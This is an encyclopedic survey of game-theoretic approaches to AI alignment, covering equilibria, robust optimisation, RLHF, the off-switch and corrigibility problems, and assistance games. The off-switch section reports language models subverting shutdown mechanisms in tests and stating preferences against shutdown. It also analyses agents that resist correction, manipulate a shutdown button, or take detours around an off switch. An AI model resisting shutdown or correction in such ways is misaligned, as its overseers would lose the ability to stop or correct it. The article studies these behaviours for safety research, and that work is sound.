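# Game-theoretic formulations of AI alignment and robust optimisation

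## Games, equilibria and worst-case optimisation

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Part of its theory comes from two older branches of mathematics. Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Robust optimisation looks for decisions that hold up in the worst case within a stated set of possibilities. The two are connected because a worst case can be treated as an opponent's move. Researchers have used them to model a person and an assistant who share a goal, a language model under attack, a system trained on an unreliable measure of success, and two AI systems arguing before a judge. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey the work on language models but do not claim that game theory solves alignment in general.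 Game-theoretic results show that some behaviour is stable or some loss is bounded only under given assumptions about who the players are, what they want and what they know.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, what each knows when it acts, the order of moves, and each player's payoff for every possible outcome. A policy (game theorists more often say "strategy") is a rule that determines what a player does in each situation it can observe. A payoff is a number that represents whatever the player pursues. For an AI system, modellers usually use the quantity that training increases.

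The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the deer or catch a hare instead. Catching the deer requires both hunters and is worth 2 to each. One hunter can catch a hare alone, which is worth 1, but a hunter who pursues the deer alone gets 0. If both hunt the deer or both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone. Each of these pairs of choices is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own policy.

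That definition does not guarantee that an equilibrium is good for the players. The hunters, for example, can be stuck hunting hares. In the prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium gives each player 1, although mutual loyalty would give them 2 each. When a game has several equilibria, the theory alone does not determine which one to expect, and the players need some convention or shared history to reach the same one.

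Suppose the hunters pool their catch and each cares only about the total. They now play a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff. They no longer have conflicting interests, but they still face a problem of information and coordination. Both hunting hares is still an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hunting the deer alone cuts the total from 2 to 1.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

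In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the loser could win by switching.

The players can instead use mixed strategies, which choose among the actions at random with set probabilities. If the first player shows heads with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 2*p* − 1 against heads and 1 − 2*p* against tails. The smaller of these is largest at *p* = ½, where both are 0. The same calculation gives ½ for the second player, and when both players show heads with this probability, neither can gain by changing strategy.

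In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure (unrandomised) strategies has an equilibrium if players may randomise among their strategies. His proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that are best replies to it, then uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some combination is a best reply to itself and is therefore an equilibrium. The proof does not give a practical way to find an equilibrium, and finding one can be very hard.

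For two-player zero-sum games John von Neumann had proved something stronger in 1928. Let *A* be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let *x* and *y* be the two players' mixed strategies. The minimax theorem states that

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^\top A y \;=\; v .$$

On the left side, the first player announces its probabilities and the second replies; the order is reversed on the right. The left side can never exceed the right, because a player does at least as well by replying to a known strategy as by announcing its own. By the theorem, the two sides are equal. Their common value *v* is called the value of the game, which is 0 in matching pennies.

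So the first player has a strategy that earns at least *v* on average against any opponent. Abraham Wald (1950) concluded from this in *Statistical Decision Functions* that neither player gains by finding out the other's strategy. An ordinary Nash equilibrium gives a much weaker guarantee, because each player's policy is a best reply only while the others keep to theirs, and it may do badly if they make mistakes or change their aims. Nash also noted that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same expected payoffs. This does not hold for games in general, as the example of the hunters shows.

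Von Neumann's version of the theorem requires randomisation and finitely many pure strategies on each side. Wald showed that it can fail with infinitely many strategies, using a game in which each player names a positive whole number and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Whoever announces a strategy first, even a mixed one, loses with probability arbitrarily close to 1, because the opponent can choose a large enough number in response. So the left side is −1 and the right side is +1.

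Later versions allow infinitely many strategies. They hold, for instance, if each side chooses from a compact convex set (in ordinary space, one that is closed, bounded and without dents or holes) and the payoff is continuous, concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. Without this curvature, the order of play can change the result. Suppose one player picks *x* between 0 and 1 to maximise (*x* − *y*)², and the other picks *y* between 0 and 1 to minimise it. If the maximiser goes first, the minimiser copies *x* and the result is 0, but if the minimiser goes first, its best choice is ½ and the result is ¼. A neural network's loss generally lacks the required curvature in the network's weights, so the theorem does not directly cover a contest in which two networks choose their weights.

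### Who moves first, and who knows what

In a Stackelberg game a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. With payoffs *J*₁ and *J*₂, Cai and colleagues write the solution as

$$\pi_2^*(\pi_1) \in \arg\max_{\pi_2} J_2(\pi_1,\pi_2), \qquad \pi_1^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_1} J_1\big(\pi_1,\pi_2^*(\pi_1)\big).$$

The leader works out the follower's best reply to each policy the leader might adopt, then adopts the policy that gives the leader the highest payoff after that reply. If the follower has several equally good replies, the solution depends on an assumption about which one it picks.

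Committing first can help or hurt. A hunter who visibly sets off after the deer makes the deer the other hunter's best choice too, and both get 2. In matching pennies, a player who shows the coin first loses, but moving first is no disadvantage if the player reveals only the odds and keeps the coin covered. The effect of committing first therefore depends on exactly what the follower sees. An attacker who knows how a defence randomises is in a different position from one who can observe each draw before acting.

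In a game of incomplete information, players do not know all the payoffs, their own or others', and have only probabilities over them. The standard way to model this is to add an opening move by an imaginary player, Nature, which has no aims here and draws the payoffs at random, then reveals the result to only some players. An uninformed player judges each action by its expected payoff and can revise its probabilities after watching what better-informed players do.

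### Nature as an opponent

Wald studied an experimenter who must choose a rule for turning data into decisions without knowing which probability distribution produces the data. He treated this as a zero-sum game in which the experimenter picks the rule, Nature picks the distribution, and the experimenter incurs the expected loss. Wald granted that Nature can hardly be said to wish the experimenter harm, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. The resulting rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome is best. It is called maximin when outcomes are measured as payoffs and minimax when they are measured as losses. Under fairly weak conditions, it leads to the same decision as minimising expected loss under the "least favourable" probabilities, which are the ones that leave the decision-maker worst off even after the best response to them.

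In Wald's game, unlike von Neumann's, the decision-maker moves first, Nature replies, and the outcome need not be an equilibrium, as Sniedovich points out in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*. For example, if one action yields 2 in the first state of the world and 3 in the second, and another yields 4 and 1, maximin over the pure actions selects the first action, which guarantees 2. But if the first state were fixed, the decision-maker would prefer the second action, which yields 4. Choosing the first action with probability ¾ and the second with probability ¼ raises the guaranteed average to 2.5, provided the state does not depend on which action is drawn.

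Robust optimisation applies the same idea to planning and engineering problems whose numbers are uncertain. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Allen Soyster's 1973 proposal to replace the probabilities with a set of possible values and optimise against the worst one. Because this treats every value in the set alike, however unlikely, it can be far too cautious. Distributionally robust optimisation instead optimises against the worst probability distribution in a set. It is usually traced to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand.

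The stated set, whether it holds inputs, distributions or rewards, is the ambiguity set. With Π for the available policies, *U* for the ambiguity set and *L*(π, *u*) for the loss of policy π when *u* is the truth, the general form is

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \max_{u \in U} \; L(\pi, u).$$

In the distributional version, *u* is a probability distribution and *L* is the expected loss under it. If a policy attains the minimum worst-case loss *v*, its loss is at most *v* for every *u* in *U*. There is no guarantee if the true *u* lies outside *U*.

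Most of the judgement therefore goes into choosing the set. Early work used all distributions with a given mean, variance or similar summary. Very different distributions can share those summaries, so these sets include some that ample data would rule out. Later work uses every distribution within some distance of the one observed in the data, with a radius the modeller can tune. If the radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate and the observed distribution approaches the true one, the problem becomes ordinary optimisation again. Kuhn and colleagues connect this family to adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs deliberately altered to mislead it. Sniedovich cautions that good performance throughout a small neighbourhood of one best guess is local robustness, and that anyone who relies on it must justify the neighbourhood's centre and size. This caution also applies to adversarial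 training.

### One choice under several rules

Leonard Savage's alternative to maximin, published in 1951, uses regret, which is the difference between the best payoff available in a state and the payoff of the action chosen. Suppose action A yields 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while action B yields 4 in both. B's regret is 6 in state 1, and A's regret is 4 in state 2.

| Choice | State 1 | State 2 | Average at equal odds | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
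|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A with probability 0.6, otherwise B | 7.6 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

If the two states are equally likely, A has the higher expected payoff, but maximin selects B. Minimax regret over the two pure actions selects A, whose worst regret is 4 against B's 6. Mixing the two actions lowers the worst expected regret further. If A is chosen with probability *p*, expected regret is 6(1 − *p*) in state 1 and 4*p* in state 2, and the two are equal at *p* = 0.6, where each is 2.4. Mixing does not improve the maximin result, because any chance of A lowers the expected payoff in state 2 below 4.

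An ambiguity set over the odds gives yet another answer, which depends on the set chosen. A beats B on average whenever state 1 has a probability above 0.4. If the decision-maker knows only that this probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55, A's worst average is 4.5 and the robust choice is A. If the range widens to 0.3 to 0.7 with the same payoffs, A's worst average drops to 3 and the robust choice is B.

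Kenneth Arrow made the classic objection to maximin in 1951, using a choice between a sure 1 and an option that pays 100 in a good state and nothing in a bad one. Maximin picks the sure 1. Arrow argued that Nature has no motive to cheat anyone of the 100, so the hope of gaining 1 in the bad state should not outweigh the chance of 100 in the good one. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent later answered that a malevolent Nature is only a device for computing a lower bound on a decision's performance. That seems right, but Sniedovich, who recounts the dispute, replies that knowing the bounds does not settle which decision is best. Arrow's objection is much weaker when the opponent is real, such as someone trying to break a system, than when the "opponent" is ordinary ignorance. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studied the competing rules through the axioms behind them.

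### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

One training method recurs in what follows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people mark which of the two they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Finally they adjust the language model to raise its score, while a penalty holds it near its starting point:

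$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* the answer that policy π gives, *r* the learned reward and π_ref the fine-tuned starting model. The *D*-term measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and τ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty matters partly because *r* is only an estimate, and a policy that is optimised too hard for *r* can get worse by the standards of the people whose choices trained *r*.

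In this form RLHF is an optimisation problem with a single decision-maker. Turning it, or any other safety problem, into a game requires adding a second player. The first question is whether that player is a person, another model, or an imaginary Nature used to derive a bound. Other questions are what payoff each player pursues, and whether it is what people care about or a proxy for it; what each player knows when it moves, including about the other's policy; and whether the solution limits losses against every opponent in a stated set or guarantees only that no player gains by deviating alone.

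## The off-switch game

A machine that pursues almost any goal has a reason to keep people from turning it off, even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, looked for conditions under which a machine would instead have an incentive to let people turn it off. They modelled the problem as a common-payoff game between a human and a robot in which only the human knows the payoff.

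Some language models have since resisted shutdown in tests. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of tasks, with a warning that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) recount in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers intend the system prompt to take precedence. In an older questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues, which *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises, models with more RLHF training stated a stronger preference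 for avoiding shutdown. These tests don't show why models resist. A model may have learned to finish tasks because training rewarded it for doing so, without weighing anyone's wishes as the players in the off-switch game do.

### Making an agent indifferent to its button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already treated shutdown as a problem of designing one agent's utility function, the numerical scale on which it ranks outcomes. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Their model agent acts, observes whether the programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. It should shut down if the button is pressed, neither prevent nor cause a press, build only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

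A fixed reward for shutting down fails because the agent gains by keeping the programmers away from the button if the reward is too low, and by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing deliberate harm, if the reward is too high. Thornley later proved a more general result, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Under standard assumptions about preferences, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects to happen with one.

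Utility indifference, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, therefore replaces the fixed reward with a compensation that depends on the agent's first action *a*₁. Let *U*_N be the utility function for the normal goal and *U*_S one that rewards shutting down. The agent receives *U*_N if nobody presses the button and *U*_S + *f*(*a*₁) if somebody does, where

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

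Expected utility is now the same with or without a press, so the agent has no incentive to change the odds of one, and it does shut down after a press. But Soares and colleagues showed that it also acts as if nobody would ever press the button, which has two bad results. If it writes software for construction machinery, it will not accept any inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command. It also gains by "managing the news". Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 on heads and nothing on tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The compensation after a press is then based on heads, which makes the plan worth 10. None of the utility functions they examined met all their requirements.

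### Acting, waiting or switching off

In their game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the meaning of a switch press by treating it as evidence about the payoff that the robot is trying to maximise.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which gives both players *U*, the action's value to the human. It can switch itself off, which gives both 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it proceed, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. If π(*U*) is the probability that the human approves an action of value *U*, the robot's incentive to wait is the expected payoff of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

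$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

If the human pressed the switch at random, π would be a constant *p* and waiting would be worth *p*𝔼[*U*]. This is never more than the larger of 𝔼[*U*] and 0, so the robot would at best be indifferent, as in the construction of Soares and colleagues.

A rational human instead approves exactly when *U* is at least 0. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the incentive to wait is then

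$$\Delta = \min\{\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0) \,\} \;\ge\; 0,$$

and it is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to *U* > 0 and to *U* < 0. Waiting keeps the gains from good actions and removes the losses from bad ones. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which never lowers the expected payoff of a decision-maker who can ignore it. It holds even for a robot that is 99% sure the action is good.

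Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once earns 6 − 8 = −2 on average. Waiting for a rational human earns 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, waiting earns 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best option.

| Robot's belief and human's error rate | Wait | Act | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
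| +10 with probability 0.6, no errors | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| +10 with probability 0.6, errors a fifth of the time | 3.2 | −2 | 0 |
| Certain of +10, errors a fifth of the time | 8 | 10 | 0 |

The last row illustrates Corollary 1: if the robot is certain of *U*, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational, and even then it only ties with the best alternative. Such a robot has nothing to learn from the human, and the human's mistakes can only lower its payoff. If the robot is uncertain and the human errs one fifth of the time, the robot should wait when its probability for +10 is between 1/3 and 8/9, switch itself off when it is lower, and act without asking when it is higher.

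Theorem 2 gives the general balance for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's own best guess, and |μ| Pr(*C*) is what the robot would expect to lose if those overrulings had nothing to do with *U*. The slope π′ measures how much more readily the human approves as the action gets better. The robot should wait when its uncertainty, weighted by that slope, exceeds the expected loss from the overrulings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this to a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, with π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)). At β = 0 the human is rational. As β grows, the human's decisions approach coin flips, the slope goes to zero, and the robot expects to lose half of |μ| by waiting. Their example is a self-driving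 car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach, because the car knows well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

### The price of extra uncertainty

Programming a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence supports strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful. In the worked example, suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.95 for +10, and the human still errs a fifth of the time. Acting then has an expected value of 8.5, and waiting 7.4. If the designer sets the robot's probability to 0.6 instead, it will wait and give up an average of 1.1 per decision.

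That loss comes from the human's errors, but uncertainty can also make the robot worse at choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what each customer wants. The average payoff peaked when the robot's uncertainty matched the signal's actual noise. Treating the signal as noisier than it was increased the robot's incentive to defer to the human but eventually lowered the payoff, and the drop was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose among. A robot with no idea what people want has no basis for proposing one action over another. A designer who wants more deference than accurate uncertainty produces must therefore accept a less useful robot.

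### Different kinds of human error

The normal distribution and the smooth error curve simplify Theorem 2, but real beliefs and mistakes may not fit them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any distribution for *U* and any error rates. It models an error-prone human as a rational player whose utility function Nature reverses with some probability. When this happens, the human and the robot play a zero-sum game.

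Five numbers then settle the robot's choice: the probability *p*⁺ that the action is good, the average values *e*⁺ and *e*⁻ of good and bad actions, and the probabilities *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ that the human decides correctly about each. Writing *p*⁻ for 1 − *p*⁺, waiting is worth *p*⁺*r*⁺*e*⁺ + *p*⁻(1 − *r*⁻)*e*⁻, and acting beats it exactly when

$$p^+(1-r^+)\,e^+ \;+\; p^-\,r^-\,e^- \;>\; 0.$$

The left side weighs the good actions that the human would wrongly block against the bad ones that the human would rightly stop.

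Whether deferring to a human is worthwhile depends on how often the human approves bad actions and how often they stop good ones, not just on their overall accuracy. In the worked example, a human who approves every good action and three quarters of the bad ones errs 30% of the time, and waiting is worth 0, no better than switching off. A human who stops every bad action and half of the good ones errs just as often, but waiting is worth 3.

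### When the machine knows things the human does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption, used above, that the human knows *U* exactly. The human and the assistant still share a payoff, and the human is still rational, but each sees only part of the situation. In the paper's main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives the payoffs below, and not running it gives 0.

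| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human must decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the human agrees. The expected payoff is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the human answers as before and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the unique optimum. The improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have blocked for fear of a crash.

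So even when the assistant has the right payoff and the human is rational, the assistant may still do best to bypass the switch. Always waiting remains optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, as in the original game. If the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to wait.

Garber and colleagues show that the assistant's best policy can involve less waiting when the human has more information. Their example is a variant of the game with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the human sees only the first digit, the pair does best if the assistant always waits, which gives a payoff of 1. When the human sees the whole number, the pair can divide the work better and raise the payoff to 4/3, but only if the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking.

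Communication can have the same effect. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always wait without loss. But when the channel is limited, one more message can turn an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. More information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff in these games, so whether less waiting is a safety problem depends on whether the payoff captures everything the human cares about. Garber and colleagues note that it may not, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

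### Learning the payoff from the human's choices

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how the robot forms its beliefs, which the original game leaves unspecified. In a signalling game, an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one, who then acts. Here the human sends the robot a set of choices they have made between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate the human's utility function, then adopts a new option, keeps the existing one or defers to the human. Because the two share a payoff, a human who knows their own preferences gains nothing by misreporting them.

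As in the earlier results, deferring is always optimal if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal if the human makes errors and the robot is certain. If the human makes errors and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the size of the errors and the degree of uncertainty. Any communication cost, however small, breaks the tie in Corollary 1, so a robot that is certain no longer defers even to a rational human.

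In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, as the theorem implies. Three methods that kept a measure of uncertainty led to similar decisions, including some to defer. The more useful finding is that a rough measure of uncertainty did nearly as well as one that takes much more computation. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models with no such measure, though in their own theorem uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deference to an error-prone human. They also call Wängberg and colleagues' error model unrealistic because it has the human minimise their own utility. This matters little when there are only two choices, since any mistake then means picking the worse one.

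*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by the same three authors, identifies a source of apparent human error in RLHF. An annotator who must choose between two answers they find incomparable may pick at random and choose differently the next time. This makes the annotator look unreliable to the robot, which then has less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore allow preferences to be incomplete.

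### A sign error in the reward

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch is most needed when the designers have made a mistake, and that their mistake may also remove the incentive to obey it. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the earlier name for the general assistance game.)

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ, while the robot considers the two values equally likely. With probability 0.1, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot's version of the reward is 2 + 52θ. The risky path then looks better to the robot whatever θ is, and the human's advice cannot change that. In 5% of all cases, the sign is reversed and θ is 1, so the robot's choice of the risky path contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. The other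 cases earn at most 2, so the expected total is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch that the robot is free to ignore changes nothing, because under the faulty reward continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0.

Now suppose the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can recommend the safe path every time and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A sound robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the expected value is +0.9.

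The hard-coded rule also fails if another route leads to the risky outcome without passing any point where the switch works. The faulty robot takes that route, and the loss is again 2.5. A large reward for shutting down makes sound robots shut down too, which reduces the game's value to zero. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals the utility the robot would otherwise have expected from the switch onwards. This works if the detour slightly lowers the robot's utility but fails if it slightly raises it, for instance because the robot can put the switch's hardware to another use.

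Defenders of reward uncertainty can reply that the robot was not uncertain enough. If it had given a 10% probability to the opposite sign, and knew that the human orders a needless shutdown about 1% of the time, a shutdown order alone would raise that probability to about 85%, enough for the robot to obey. Carey answers that designers would have to provide for every error that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible rewards and worlds is intractable. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with an agent that is meant to maximise people's internal satisfaction but does not know what produces it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent may not value learning at all, or may doubt that it will learn people's actual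 preferences.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) offers a different defence, that any method can fail if its builders implement it wrongly. This is also true of a hard-coded switch, and Carey grants that some part of the system must work. But Carey's argument is stronger here, because engineers can verify a small shutdown module and have much less to get right in it than in an entire reward function and set of prior beliefs.

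Freedman and Gleave themselves find that modest changes to the game undo its guarantee. In one example, the game runs for 100 rounds with two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down, the robot does better to stay on and ask about the other action, because 99 rounds remain. Letting the human reply "wait" as a third option fixes this case, but mistakes in judging long plans and the burden of constant questions cause further problems. Freedman and Gleave suggest that such failures may be mild, since the robot typically drops the rejected proposal and pauses or asks again. They also doubt that anyone would want a household robot that sought approval before picking up each mug. This is a fair defence of a robot whose uncertainty is accurate, but it does not extend to Carey's faulty robot, which takes the −50 action directly.

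A system can have both reward uncertainty and a protected switch, and Carey thought it feasible to describe one in the CIRL framework. Later proposals rank the goals instead of adding them up. Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no gain on the task can outweigh it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks deference first, followed by keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and finally the task. He proves that the resulting agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. The goal of keeping the switch accessible addresses Carey's example, in which the robot takes a detour that keeps it away from any place where the human can give an order, and so never disobeys one.

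## Assistance games, where only the human knows the shared goal

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the general assistance game, in which a human and a robot both act over many steps and share a payoff that only the human knows.

The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this method for alignment. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward would try to get coffee for itself instead of for its owner. Second, the method assumes that people act as they would if no robot were watching, so it doesn't allow for them teaching the robot. For example, someone making coffee as efficiently as possible would not stop to show the robot where the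 spare coffee is.

### The game and its best pair of policies

The game has a set of world states *S*, a set of actions for each player, *A*^H for the human and *A*^R for the robot, and a set Θ of possible goals. Chance draws a starting state and a goal θ from a distribution that both players know, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward *R*, which depends on θ. The state then changes with probabilities that depend on both actions. The value of a pair of policies is

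$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\, \theta)\Big],$$

where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The goal θ can encode anything that fixes the task, such as the tests that a piece of code must pass.

Because the players share one payoff, every pair of policies has a single value, and with finitely many states, actions and goals, some pair attains the highest value. That pair is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who deviates alone only produces another pair, whose value cannot be higher. But a human and a robot can also be stuck in a worse equilibrium, like the hunters who both hunt hares. Even the best pair maximises only the average value over randomly drawn goals, so a person with an unusual goal may still get poor help.

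Planning for two players with different private information is extremely hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier, because the human's only private information is θ, which never changes. They imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see and gives each a rule to follow. The coordinator's problem has only |*S*| × |Θ| hidden states, and some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ (the probability it gives to each goal). This calculation assumes that both players follow the coordinator's rules, but nobody can program the human to do so. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly, and measures their joint regret.

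### Teaching by example

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a game about making paperclips and staples. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below ½, estimates it at ¼ and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 1, but the robot infers that the human is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each always gives a total of 51, while making two staples gives 92(1 − θ), so the human should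 make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

Later work calls a human's play pedagogic when the human chooses actions partly to inform the robot. The robot's play is pragmatic if the robot interprets the actions as chosen for that purpose, and literal if it assumes that the human acts as if alone. Designers do not have to reward teaching or learning separately, because both raise the shared payoff. Using 500 random reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated human steer a robot around a grid before the robot acted alone. The robot did better alone after a demonstration designed to teach, which visited several good areas, than after an expert demonstration, which went straight to the best spot and stayed there.

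### Planning around a fixed model of the human

Most practical work fixes a model of the human, π_H, and looks for the robot's best reply. The human then becomes part of the environment, and the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the state. Here the unseen part is θ. After each human action the robot revises its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

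$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

An action can now be worth taking for the information it brings, so the robot's best policy may be to ask a question or to wait and watch the human. But the human model π_H determines what the robot learns from the human's actions, and the resulting policy is a best response to that model even if real people behave differently.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a much larger problem of this kind than earlier work, which had considered fewer than 20 possible goals. In its version of the video game Minecraft, a human builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten block types, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions and over 10^400 possible goals. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal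 of a block and −1 for each incorrect one. The assistant can help dig out the foundation with little knowledge of the goal, but it needs to know much more to help with decoration.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. PPO learned to build a house from a known blueprint but gave almost no help when the goal was hidden. They think the reward was too noisy, because it depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and because a reasonable guess can still be wrong and lose a point. Early in training, the assistant mainly learns that touching blocks tends to lose points, so it does almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the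 assistant may gain by stopping the human from placing blocks and placing them itself.

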